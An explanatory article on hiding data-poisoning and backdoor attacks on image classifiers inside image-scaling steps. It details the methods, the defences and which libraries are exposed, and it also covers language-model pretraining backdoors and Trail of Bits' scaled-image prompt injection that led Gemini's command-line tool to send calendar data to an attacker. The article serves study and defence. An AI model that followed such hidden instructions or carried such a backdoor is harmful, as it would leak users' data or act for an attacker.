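# Erwin Quiring and Konrad Rieck on Hiding Data Poisoning with Image-Scaling Attacks

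## Data poisoning and the problem of visible traces

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone manipulates training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Erwin Quiring and Konrad Rieck of the Technische Universität Braunschweig showed that an attacker can hide this manipulation from people who inspect the images, because the altered content appears only after software scales the images down for a neural network. The hidden poisoning worked about as well as undisguised poisoning, and the detectors of the time missed hidden backdoors, one of the two kinds of poisoning Quiring and Rieck tested. They posted the paper in March 2020 and presented it that year at the IEEE Deep Learning and Security Workshop.

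Papers from 2017 and 2018 had already described both kinds of poisoning, and in 2019 a Chinese research team discovered that an attacker can make an image's content change when the image is scaled down. Quiring and Rieck combined poisoning with this scaling attack because of how image classifiers learn and because the older poisoning methods left visible traces.

### How an image classifier learns

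An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". The picture enters as a long row of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a probability for each label, and the classifier returns the most probable one. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function to the next layer.

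Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers collect training images x₁, x₂, … with known labels z₁, z₂, … and let an algorithm search for the weights Θ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

F_Θ is the network with weights Θ, and the loss L measures how far its prediction is from the label. The algorithm only approximates the minimum because the exact solution is too hard to compute. The developers then measure accuracy on validation images that were not used in training.

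An attacker can exploit this procedure. If many training images with a yellow square are labeled "speed limit", a network that associates the square with that label has a lower loss than one that does not. Validation can expose the association only if some validation images also contain yellow squares.

Fully connected layers also fix the size of the input image, because each has a set number of weights for a set number of incoming values. VGG19 and InceptionV3, two standard networks for recognising objects, take images of 224 × 224 and 299 × 299 pixels. For VGG19, that makes 150,528 numbers in three colours. Quiring (2021) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, that designers often choose small inputs to save computation. Most photographs are larger, so a scaling algorithm shrinks them before they reach the network, both in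 training and in use. A person who checks the original files therefore sees different images from the ones the network learns from.

### Backdoors: the stop sign with a sticker

An attacker needs a way into the training process. Quiring's dissertation lists several: an insider may have access to the data, a customer may pay an outside company to do the training, developers may build on a stranger's published model, or a system may keep learning from external data.

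*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) starts with a hypothetical customer who sends a network design and a training set to an outside company, gets the finished weights back, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on a private set of validation images. A dishonest trainer can pass this check and still plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that a chosen pattern, the trigger, switches on. The model handles all other inputs normally. To plant a backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, drew the trigger on the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

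They began with handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the corner as a trigger. For all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the images with the bright pixel. The attack still succeeded when marked images made up only 10% of the training set.

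The better-known experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and the attacker wanted stop signs to be classified as speed limits.

| Trigger | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits | Average accuracy on unmarked signs | Accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs |
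|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The averages would probably satisfy a customer who checked nothing else. But the last column shows that accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell with every trigger, by 12 points with the bomb. A customer who compared the accuracy for each class with that of an unpoisoned network might have become suspicious.

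Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is only an illustration, but it shows that a trigger drawn into training images by software can work as a physical object. The backdoor also partly survived when the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs. Afterwards, its accuracy was 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones.

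Anyone who opened the poisoned training set, however, would find stop signs with a yellow square on them, labeled "speed limit". Even if they took the square for a real sticker, they would see that the label was wrong.

### Clean labels: a bird among the dogs

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) removed the need for wrong labels in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. In clean-label poisoning, every manipulated training image keeps its correct label, so the attacker needs no influence over the people who assign labels. The aim is also narrower than a backdoor's. The attacker picks one image, such as a photograph of a bird, and wants the trained network to classify it as a dog. The attack requires no trigger and no change to that photograph.

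Their main technique exploits the network's features, the numbers that come out of its second-to-last layer and summarise what the picture contains. Write f(x) for the features of an image x, t for the chosen bird, and b for an ordinary picture of a dog. The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + c · ‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the bird, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and the constant c sets the balance. The resulting image looks like a dog, so a person labels it "dog", but its features almost coincide with the bird's. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision. When training moves the boundary between the classes to put this image on the dog side, the bird tends to end up on that side too. The method assumes that the attacker knows the network and its weights, which is plausible when developers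 start from a public model.

The attack succeeded in every trial when the victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained model. Shafahi and colleagues trained InceptionV3 to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each and one poisoned image. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different image to be misclassified, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The setting helped considerably, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, enough to fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% success in other settings.

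When the victim retrained all the layers, one poisoned image failed. The early layers changed during training until the odd dog had dog-like features again, and the bird stayed where it was. Shafahi and colleagues therefore added a cruder device, a faint overlay of the chosen image:

new picture = γ · t + (1 − γ) · b

With γ at 0.3, each pixel is a blend of 30% bird and 70% dog. A feature collision depends on quirks of one trained network, which further training can remove. The overlay adds real traces of the bird to the dog picture, and the network cannot easily learn to ignore them, especially when they appear in many different dog pictures. With 50 poisoned images, the attack made the network classify the bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. In a second test, with aeroplanes and frogs, it succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and for 70% of those that the network had recognised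 with the least confidence. These tests used a small network with an accuracy of only 74.5% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. In one example that the researchers examined, the attack failed if they left out any one of the overlay, the feature collision or the variety of base pictures. Quiring and Rieck nevertheless describe only the overlay in their version.

Clean labels make it easier for an outsider to attack. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could leave poisoned pictures on the web and wait for a data-collecting program to pick them up. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a cost of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned web images.

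### What an inspector can see

Both methods visibly change the picture, a weakness that Quiring and Rieck set out to remove. A filled square in the corner of every tenth photograph is hard to miss. The overlay is subtler, but a faint outline remains visible. Their example blends the same dog into several pictures of cats, which teaches a network to classify that dog as a cat.

How much visible traces hurt the attacker depends on who inspects the images. Shafahi and colleagues thought that an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly pass a CIFAR-10 picture with a 30% overlay, though not one with 50%. They also conceded that their frogs with hidden aeroplanes looked less clean than their dogs with hidden birds. Quiring and Rieck used the same 30% and considered it noticeable. Both papers' judgements rest on their own example pictures, not on tests with human inspectors. The two views are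 compatible, since someone hurriedly labelling thousands of tiny images will overlook things that an auditor finds by comparing suspicious pictures side by side.

An attacker could make the overlay fainter, but Shafahi and colleagues found that lowering the opacity also lowered the success rate. An attacker could also choose small changes more effectively. *MetaPoison* (2020), which appeared a month after the workshop paper, did this by approximating how training would respond to each change, and achieved clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch. Quiring and Rieck kept the poison at its original strength and hid it in the image-scaling step between the file and the network.

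This protects the attacker against people who look at the original files, but the trigger remains in the small image that the network receives. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning into those that remove suspicious samples before training, those that limit the damage during training, and those that examine the finished model or its inputs. Many of these could operate on the scaled images. Quiring and Rieck acknowledge this but did not test any of them.

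### Quiring and the public discussion

Quiring was a doctoral student in Rieck's institute when the paper appeared, and he defended his dissertation in October 2021. He came to machine learning from digital watermarking, which hides a signal in a picture so that it survives attempts to remove it. One chapter of the dissertation compares attacks in the two fields. His page at CASA, a security research centre of Ruhr University Bochum, lists later work on deepfake detection and on forged watermarks in AI-generated images.

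Quiring has discussed the threat mostly in his academic writing. His dissertation opens with an example about traffic signs, in which someone with access to the training data adds a small symbol to a few images, and the trained classifier reads signs correctly until the symbol appears. He adds that image scaling lets the attacker hide the symbol in the training data. In December 2023 he spoke about detecting such attacks at a security conference in Austin, as MLSEC's *Research Group* page announced. The slides, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), name two dangers, false predictions when the model is used and hidden manipulation during training. They say that the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm, while the workshop paper says the attacker must also know the network's input size.

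Rieck usually spoke for the work in the 2020 press coverage. TU Braunschweig (2020) quoted his explanation that people see the original image while the system learns from the scaled-down, manipulated one. It also quoted him as saying, "So far, no cases of attack have been reported." A release from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where Rieck was a fellow, quotes a warning about manipulated traffic signs without naming the speaker. For *Image-scaling attacks highlight dangers of adversarial machine learning*, TechTalks interviewed Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, who had no part in the work. Chen thought the attack more practical than those that require full knowledge of a model and less practical than those that require none, and he pointed out that it only affects image systems with a scaling step.

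### Poisoning research in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns large language models, where the number of poisoned samples has turned out to matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 250 documents were enough, or 0.00016% of the largest training run, while 100 generally were not. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so more complicated behaviour may require a different number. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) proposes scaling laws that differ between regimes, though its plots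 show the damage to a model's performance on clean text, not how often a trigger works. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models that carry out tasks in a computer's command line, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. In one test, where the trigger was a rare string of text, a model of 4 billion parameters produced the attacker's output in 1.1% of attempts after its initial training, 16.2% after the first round of further training and 12.5% after the last. Without the trigger, the rate on the same prompts was at most 0.06% after further training.

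## How an image can change when it is scaled down

Quiring and Rieck hid their data poisoning with the image-scaling attack that Xiao, Chen and colleagues had introduced in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). The attacker changes only a few pixels of the large image. In the first example, Caffe, a software framework for neural networks, shrank a 672 × 224 pixel picture of a sheep to 224 × 224, and the classifier received a picture of a wolf.

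An image-scaling attack starts with a harmless original, the source image S, and the target image T, which the attacker wants the network to receive. The attacker turns S into the attack image A, and scaling turns A into the output image D.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked the commercial image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which do not disclose how they scale uploads. Networks come in few input sizes and libraries offer few scaling algorithms, so the researchers could test every combination they considered with 150 images. They then made 935 attack images from photographs in 17 categories, none of them sheep, using one picture of a sheep as the target for all of them. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely answer for every attack image. Azure returns a list of tags, which included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for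 more than 60% of the images. All four companies acknowledged the problem, and the three Chinese ones were working on a fix when the paper appeared.

### The optimisation problem

The attacker has two goals: D should resemble T, and A should resemble S. Without the second goal the task would be trivial, because the attacker could paste T over S. Write Δ for the change to the source image, so that A = S + Δ. The attacker looks for the Δ that minimises

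‖Δ‖²  subject to  ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

while every pixel value of S + Δ stays between 0 and 255. The first expression adds up the squared changes to all the pixels. The second is the largest difference between the output and the target at any pixel, and ε is the error that the attacker tolerates there. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1% of the maximum pixel value, or about 2.5 brightness levels.

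Standard software can solve this problem because each output pixel is a weighted average of some original pixels, with weights that depend only on the scaling algorithm and the two image sizes. Most libraries scale in one direction and then in the other, so scaling is approximately a matrix product, scale(A) = L · A · R. The attacker can therefore work through the image one column or row at a time.

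The formula does not include the neural network, so unlike a feature collision, the attack works against any network that receives the scaled image.

The formula measures squared pixel differences, which only roughly approximate what a person notices. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a white source image with a black target, where even the best solution leaves dark dots on the white. They also note that the attack needs a large difference in size between A and D, and that cropping or blurring the image before scaling can spoil the attack unless the attacker knows about the cropping or blurring and can compensate.

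### Why a few pixels are enough

Xiao and colleagues attributed the effect to undersampling but did not analyse it further. Quiring, Klein and colleagues analysed it in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, the USENIX paper, which they wrote at the same time as the workshop paper.

To compute an output pixel, a scaling algorithm places a small window, the kernel, over the original and averages the pixels inside it with certain weights. The kernel width σ is the number of neighbouring pixels that the window covers along one axis. For the next output pixel the window moves on by the scaling ratio β, which is the side length of the original divided by that of the scaled image. If β is larger than σ, the windows leave gaps, and the pixels in the gaps have no influence on the result. For square images, the share of pixels that count is at most

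σ² / β²

Take a row of eight pixels, all with the value 200, that an algorithm scales to two. The ratio is 4. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each group of four and ignores the rest. If an attacker sets those two pixels to 0, the row becomes

0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200

and the output is 0, 0. The scaled row is black although six of the eight original pixels are as bright as before. An algorithm that averages each group of four gives 150, 150 instead. To get 0, 0 from that algorithm, the attacker would have to blacken the entire row.

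In two dimensions, the share of original pixels that affect the scaled image shrinks with the square of the scaling ratio β. Scaling an image from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32 gives β = 8. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a kernel width of 1, so it uses at most 1/64 of the pixels, or 1,024 out of 65,536. Bilinear scaling usually has a kernel width of 2, so it uses at most 4/64, or 4,096 pixels.

The true share can be lower because bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos scaling give neighbouring pixels zero weight when the centre of the window falls exactly on a pixel. At some whole-number ratios this happens everywhere in the image, and all three algorithms then behave like nearest-neighbour scaling. Quiring and colleagues found the effect at odd whole-number ratios in the image library OpenCV and at every whole-number ratio in TensorFlow 1.14. In the 256-pixel example, TensorFlow's bilinear scaling therefore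 used only 1,024 pixels, while OpenCV's used the full 4,096. If the original were 224 × 224 pixels, the ratio would be 7 and OpenCV's share would also drop, from 4/49 to 1/49.

TensorFlow has since changed its scaling formula. An example in TensorFlow's current documentation shrinks a grid from five rows to three, and the first output row blends two-thirds of the first input row with one-third of the second. The old formula would have copied the first row unchanged. The new values match OpenCV's formula, so even ratios should no longer have this effect.

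In signal processing, this is a case of aliasing. Someone who samples a signal too rarely cannot tell a fast oscillation from a slow one, because both can pass through the same sample points. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples per cycle of the fastest oscillation. An attack image contains detail too fine for the scaling algorithm's sampling rate, and the attacker chooses that detail so that the samples form another picture.

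### What people noticed

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, the standard image library for Python, and listed the kernel widths:

| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | – | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

When the formula for the window's width includes the scaling ratio β, the window grows with the ratio and leaves no gaps between neighboring windows. At a ratio of 5, Pillow's bilinear window is ten pixels wide, while OpenCV's is still two.

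To test whether this mattered, the researchers paired each of 600 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a target image from another class. They used scaling ratios from 2 to 10. After scaling, VGG19 almost always recognised the target, whichever library and algorithm they attacked. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear scaling. So even a wide kernel rarely stops an attacker who does not care how the attack image looks.

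The researchers then asked 36 people what they saw. Each participant looked at three attack images from each of five ranges of ratios and chose one or more of three classes: the source's, the target's, and an unrelated one. An attack counted as hidden only if the participant chose the source class alone. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attack images went unnoticed at ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the participants noticed the target every time, but Pillow's nearest-neighbour scaling gave no such protection.

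These participants had a list that included the hidden class, so they probably looked more closely than someone labelling thousands of pictures would. Attacks at ratios below 5 may therefore go unnoticed more often in practice than they did in the study.

### Prevention by averaging or by repairing pixels

Quiring and colleagues wanted to make the attack fail during scaling. They considered detection alone insufficient, because a system that rejects an image still has to do something instead.

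Their simpler recommendation is area scaling, which all three libraries offer. In TensorFlow's definition, each output pixel is the average of all the original pixels it covers, weighted by how much of each one's area falls inside it. Every original pixel therefore affects the result, and none has much more weight than its neighbours. This method produced 150, 150 in the row of eight.

The researchers tested area scaling against two adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to a known defence. The first spread small changes over every pixel of a block, and the second changed as few pixels as possible. Both produced the target after scaling in every case, but the target was also visible in every attack image before scaling. The second attack had to change about half the pixels in most images, and 28% in the most favourable ones.

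A harder test of area scaling let the attacker pick the source image that already looked most like the target. The similarity between source and attack image then rose from 8.6 to 16 decibels for the first attack and from 6.7 to 12 for the second, where values above 25 mean a strong match. Quiring and colleagues had defined an attack below 15 as a failure, so the first attack's average was slightly above their threshold. They still judged area scaling robust because they could see the target in all the images. That judgement is plausible, but it is based on their own inspection, not on the user study.

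Area scaling reduces accuracy. The row of eight pixels came out as 150, 150 instead of the original 200, 200, and in a photograph such leftover changes look like noise. VGG19 no longer recognised the target, but sometimes failed to recognise the source as well.

The selective median filter removes the remnants. It first identifies the pixels that the scaling algorithm will use. It then takes a window around each one, twice the scaling ratio in width and height, leaves out any other pixels that the algorithm will use, and replaces the pixel with the median of the rest. In the row of eight, all the remaining values are 200, so the filter restores both blackened pixels and nearest-neighbour scaling returns 200, 200. To control the median, an attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window.

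The filter stopped every attack that had previously both worked and stayed hidden. Depending on the library and algorithm, VGG19 returned to its original prediction for 99.6% to 100% of the attack images and was right on 98.9% to 99.6% of unmodified images. With a variant that needs less computation and picks a random pixel from the window, these rates were 88.1% to 97.7% for attack images and 89.1% to 98.0% for unmodified ones.

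The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio, and both filters are much slower than plain nearest-neighbour scaling. But they took only about a tenth of the time VGG19 needed to classify the image, so the delay matters mainly in systems that scale images without running a large network on them. Adaptive attacks on the median filter began to succeed only when the attacker could change more than about 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left obvious traces.

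Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz objected in 2022 that defences that stop scaling attacks used alone can fail when the attacker also exploits weaknesses in the neural network that receives the scaled image.

### What the libraries do by default today

Many developers never choose a scaling algorithm, so how exposed their systems are depends on the defaults. Pillow 6.0, the version Quiring and colleagues examined, used nearest-neighbour scaling by default. According to Pillow's *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* release notes, that version changed the default to bicubic scaling, except for images with a fixed colour palette and pure black-and-white images, which still get nearest-neighbour scaling. Pillow's *Concepts* says the current bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters use all the pixels that may contribute to an output pixel.

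PyTorch, which much current research uses, also smooths by default. Its image package has done so for bilinear and bicubic scaling since version 0.17, according to PyTorch's *Resize* page. Before that, it smoothed Pillow images by default but not tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks process, so the same line of code could be fairly safe with Pillow images but vulnerable with tensors.

TensorFlow's defaults are weaker because the resizing function of Keras, its high-level interface, uses bilinear scaling with smoothing switched off, according to TensorFlow's documentation. OpenCV also defaults to bilinear scaling, according to OpenGenus' *Different Interpolation methods in OpenCV*. In the version that Quiring and colleagues examined, this scaling used two pixels per axis to compute each output pixel, whatever the scaling ratio. A developer who keeps either library's default settings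 is still exposed to image-scaling attacks when the original images are large.

### Hidden text in images for language models

Many newer models accept images of different sizes, but the software around them often shrinks large uploads. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that an attacker can exploit this step to hide written instructions for a language model. The user sees a harmless picture, and the text appears only in the scaled copy that the model receives. The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on the AI service Genspark. In one demonstration, Gemini's command-line tool, which was configured to approve such actions without asking, sent a user's calendar data to the attacker.

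Research on the same threat has found lower success rates when the scaling is mild. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to work written instructions into textured scenes such as foliage and woven fabric. They counted a success when a model failed to report the text in the 512 × 512 image but did report it in a scaled copy. Across four commercial models and 300 images, the average success rate was 58.75% for copies of 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. When web-browsing agents encountered the images, only about 4% acted as the attacker wanted.

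*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reported much higher rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with only 20 images. The rate is given as 84.5% in the abstract and 87% to 91% in the results section, so the figures are weak evidence.

Unlike Xiao and colleagues' images, those of Zhao and colleagues do not depend on pixels that the algorithm skips. The letters are part of the scene's coarse pattern of light and dark, like a face in a mosaic that becomes clear from across the room, so averaging should not remove them. The experiment tested whether the models reported the text, not whether people could see it at full size.

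Averaging can also make different images identical. A row of four pixels with values 0, 200, 200, 200 has the same average as a row of four at 150, so a network that receives only the average cannot tell them apart. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, built pairs of pictures this way. In one pair, the first picture contains three marks and the second contains two, but they are identical bit for bit after scaling to half the size, so no model that receives the scaled versions can count the marks correctly in both. Pillow's equivalent of area scaling allowed such pairs at every ratio for which the researchers managed to reconstruct its arithmetic. This is compatible with the USENIX paper, because area scaling makes it hard to insert a chosen picture into the network's input, whereas Cakiroglu and colleagues hid a detail of the original from the network.

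### Choosing an algorithm or showing the scaled image

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of scaling images down. If they must scale images, it recommends showing users a preview of what the model receives. The company considers looking for the least vulnerable algorithm a poor defence, but Quiring and colleagues recommend doing so or, alternatively, using a median filter.

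Trail of Bits reports no tests of area scaling or the median filter, so its article is not evidence that either fails against the attack of Xiao and colleagues. The results of Zhao and colleagues support Trail of Bits's position better, because no choice of algorithm will remove text that survives averaging. Trail of Bits considers a different defense the strongest, which is that text inside an image should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user confirms it. This protects people who use AI agents, but it does not protect an image classifier.

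Xiao and colleagues had already considered rejecting every image that does not match the network's input size, but thought this unworkable for internet services because users upload pictures of all sizes. A limit on size is easier to accept and still helps. If no upload is more than twice as wide or high as the network's input, the scaling ratio β is at most 2, and bilinear windows leave no gaps. Nearest-neighbour scaling would still ignore up to three-quarters of the pixels.

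A person who uploads one photograph to a chatbot can check a preview of it, but developers who collect a million training images cannot expect anyone to check every preview. Area scaling or the median filter is a more practical protection for training data. Developers who do inspect samples can show their inspectors the scaled copies instead of the original files.

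## Hiding backdoors and clean-label poison: assumptions, experiments and later use

Quiring and Rieck set out to deceive inspectors who open the original files. Their workshop paper describes two attackers with different things to hide: an outside company that trains the network, and an insider who can alter only the training data.

The outside trainer is in the same position as the dishonest company in BadNets. The customer never examines the training data, so the trainer can poison it openly. After training, however, the trainer submits images with the trigger to the customer's system, and anyone who looks at one can see the trigger and may realise that someone has tampered with the network. The trainer therefore uses the scaling attack to hide the trigger in these images.

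Hiding a backdoor trigger with an image-scaling attack helps only an attacker who can submit a finished image file, for example through an upload form. A sticker used as a trigger on a real traffic sign remains visible to passers-by.

The insider cannot influence the training procedure or the weights, but can use a scaling attack to hide the poison from colleagues who may look through the training images. Quiring and Rieck consider this especially useful for physical triggers such as stickers. Nobody finds the sticker in the training set, and an ordinary sticker on a real sign later activates the backdoor without a scaling attack.

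### What the attacker has to know

Both attackers need to know the scaling algorithm and the network's input size. Quiring and Rieck call this plausible for an insider or for someone who trains the network. This is easy to accept for the insider but less so for the outside trainer. The input size is part of the network's design, but the customer's own software scales the images once the network is in use. The customer could also switch to another library.

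An attacker without inside access can find out both by querying the service, as the team that discovered the scaling attack did. The algorithm does not always matter. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, the 2023 paper by Quiring, Andreas Müller and Rieck, points out that an attacker who can choose the original image's size can pick a scaling ratio at which OpenCV and TensorFlow behave like nearest-neighbour scaling.

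But queries only reveal how a running service scales its images. Developers who are still collecting training data have no service to query, so an attacker who leaves poisoned pictures on the web for them has to guess that they will use common default settings.

### Source and target images in the three attacks

Quiring and Rieck combined the scaling attack with poisoning in three ways:

| | Trigger hidden in use | Trigger hidden in training data | Overlay hidden in training data |
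|---|---|---|---|
| Source image S | Test image without the trigger | Training image without the trigger | Training image X from the class the attacker wants as the answer |
| Target image T | The same image at input size, with the trigger | The same image at input size, with the trigger | X at input size, with a faint overlay of Z |
| Label of the poisoned training images | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
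| What the attacker submits later | An attack image | An image with a visible or a hidden trigger | Z, unchanged |

Z is the one image the attacker wants the network to misclassify, such as the dog in Quiring and Rieck's example, and each X is a different picture of a cat. As in Poison Frogs, the overlay is a blend of 30% Z and 70% X. The attack image looks like X at full size and shows the overlay only after scaling.

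Hiding the trigger in the training data leaves the wrong label visible. An auditor who opens one of these files sees an ordinary ship labelled "frog", with no square to explain the label. The overlay leaves no such clue, because the auditor sees a cat labelled "cat".

### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Quiring and Rieck trained a small network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 10,000 for validation. The network takes 32 × 32 pixel images, so they could train it many times for different attacks.

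CIFAR-10 images already have that size, so the researchers first enlarged them to 256 × 256 pixels with OpenCV's Lanczos algorithm and then shrank them again with TensorFlow's bilinear scaling. They used different algorithms because using the same one for both steps made the attacks even harder to detect, which they thought might be unrealistic. They set the permitted error ε to one brightness level per pixel.

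The trigger was a filled black square in the lower-left corner. Quiring and Rieck repeated the experiment with each of the ten classes as the target class and averaged the results, leaving out test images that already belonged to that class. With 5% of the training data (2,000 images) poisoned, the network classified almost all test images with the trigger as the target class. Its accuracy on unmodified images hardly changed.

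Hiding the square in the test images, or in both the test and training images, did not reduce the success rate. This follows almost directly from the value of ε. After scaling, a hidden trigger differs from an open one by at most one brightness level at any pixel, so the network receives practically the same input either way.

The wrong labels are a bigger problem for the insider than the paper suggests. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so each has about 4,000 of the 40,000 training images. After the attacker gives 2,000 images the target label, nearly a third of the images with that label are mislabeled. An auditor who looked at a dozen of them would almost certainly notice, however well the attacker had hidden the squares.

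To test the overlay, Quiring and Rieck drew 50 random class pairs, picked a random image Z for each, and varied the number of poisoned images. The attack succeeded more often with more poisoned images, as in the original Poison Frogs results. Hiding the overlay lowered the success rate slightly, but this may be due to chance, since one different outcome among 50 pairs changes the rate by two percentage points.

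### What remains visible

The scaling attack concealed the overlay better than the square. Quiring and Rieck found unusual noise where the square was hidden, though they thought someone checking quickly would probably miss it. They could not see the hidden overlay even when they looked closely.

The pixel values explain the difference. At a scaling ratio of 8, TensorFlow's old bilinear scaling used one pixel in 64. To hide a black square on a light background with the value 200, the attacker has to set every such pixel in that corner to about 0, which leaves a grid of black dots. For the overlay, suppose that the corresponding pixel of Z has the value 50. The attacker then needs

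0.3 · 50 + 0.7 · 200 = 155

and a dot of 155 is much harder to see against 200 than a black one. Quiring and Rieck concluded that the scaling attack conceals poison best when the poison is a weak signal spread over a large area.

Quiring and Rieck judged this from their own example pictures and did not test it with other people. The user study in the USENIX paper did not test it either, because its participants looked at attacks that replaced the whole image, not at hidden squares or faint overlays.

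The enlarged images make it harder to predict what people would notice in practice, because they are blurry and have no fine texture to mask isolated dots. Real photographs might conceal the poison better. But the set-up favoured the attacker. To reach a ratio of 8 with VGG19, a photograph would have to measure 1,792 pixels on each side. Phone cameras exceed that, but many pictures on the web are smaller. OpenCV's bilinear scaling would also have forced the attacker to alter four times as many pixels.

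Quiring and Rieck also concede that their backdoor needed a relatively large amount of poisoned data, because its trigger was a plain square not adapted to the network. Other backdoors need far less. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) describe an attack on face recognition that used a pair of glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 0.01% of the training data poisoned. Since the scaling attack works with any trigger, an attacker could in principle hide one that needs less poisoned data.

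### Tests on photographs and traffic signs

In the 2023 paper, Quiring, Müller and Rieck used real photographs to check that their example backdoors worked. They took a VGG19 network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 2,000 unmodified photographs and 350 with a hidden black square, all 350 labelled with one randomly chosen target class. They then tested the network on 235 other photographs with hidden squares. The target class was among its five most probable answers for 75.66% of them, averaged over ten target classes and several scaling algorithms. On unmodified photographs, the share with the correct class among the top five fell from 95.70% to 93.48%.

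This removes the doubt about artificially enlarged images, but the test favors the attack in other ways. About 15% of the training images carried the trigger, three times the share in the workshop paper. Counting the top five answers is also more lenient than counting only the first, although a given class would rarely appear among the top five of a thousand by chance. The researchers also selected photographs that had already worked well in attacks on the whole image.

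In the same appendix they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. The backdoor succeeded for 68% of the marked images when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and for 97% when 10% was poisoned. Hiding the trigger in the test images changed the success rate by less than one percentage point.

In *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*, Reif (2024) ran separate tests on German traffic signs in 43 classes. She enlarged the pictures to 800 × 800 pixels and attacked nearest-neighbour scaling to 64 × 64. The trigger was a yellow patch whose shape, size and position varied so that the network would also react to a real sticker. With 5% of the training images poisoned and wrongly labelled, the network classified 99.03% of the signs with the patch as the attacker wanted. Its accuracy on signs without the patch was 97.08%, compared with 97.14% for a network trained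 on unpoisoned images.

Reif also tried to plant a trigger without changing any labels, which Quiring and Rieck had not done. She hid a green rectangle only in pictures that already belonged to the target class. The attack succeeded on 22.85% of the marked signs at a poisoning rate of 5%, 79.26% at 10% and 93.46% at 30%. These poisoning rates must refer to the target class alone, because Reif tested rates up to 70% and no single class makes up that much of the data. They therefore cannot be compared directly with the 5% in her other test.

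Guo and colleagues explain that a trigger is harder to plant with correct labels because the network can recognise a poisoned picture by the same features as any other picture of its class, which makes it less likely to learn the trigger. With a wrong label, those features don't match the label, so the network has to learn to use something else.

In a third test, Reif modified every training picture of two classes of sign so that it scaled down to a picture of the other class, but kept the labels that matched the large pictures. The network confused the two classes in more than 98% of cases. However, it also confused them when the signs were unmodified, and overall accuracy fell to 84.94%. Anyone who checked the accuracy for each class would discover the attack immediately.

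### Where a survey places the method

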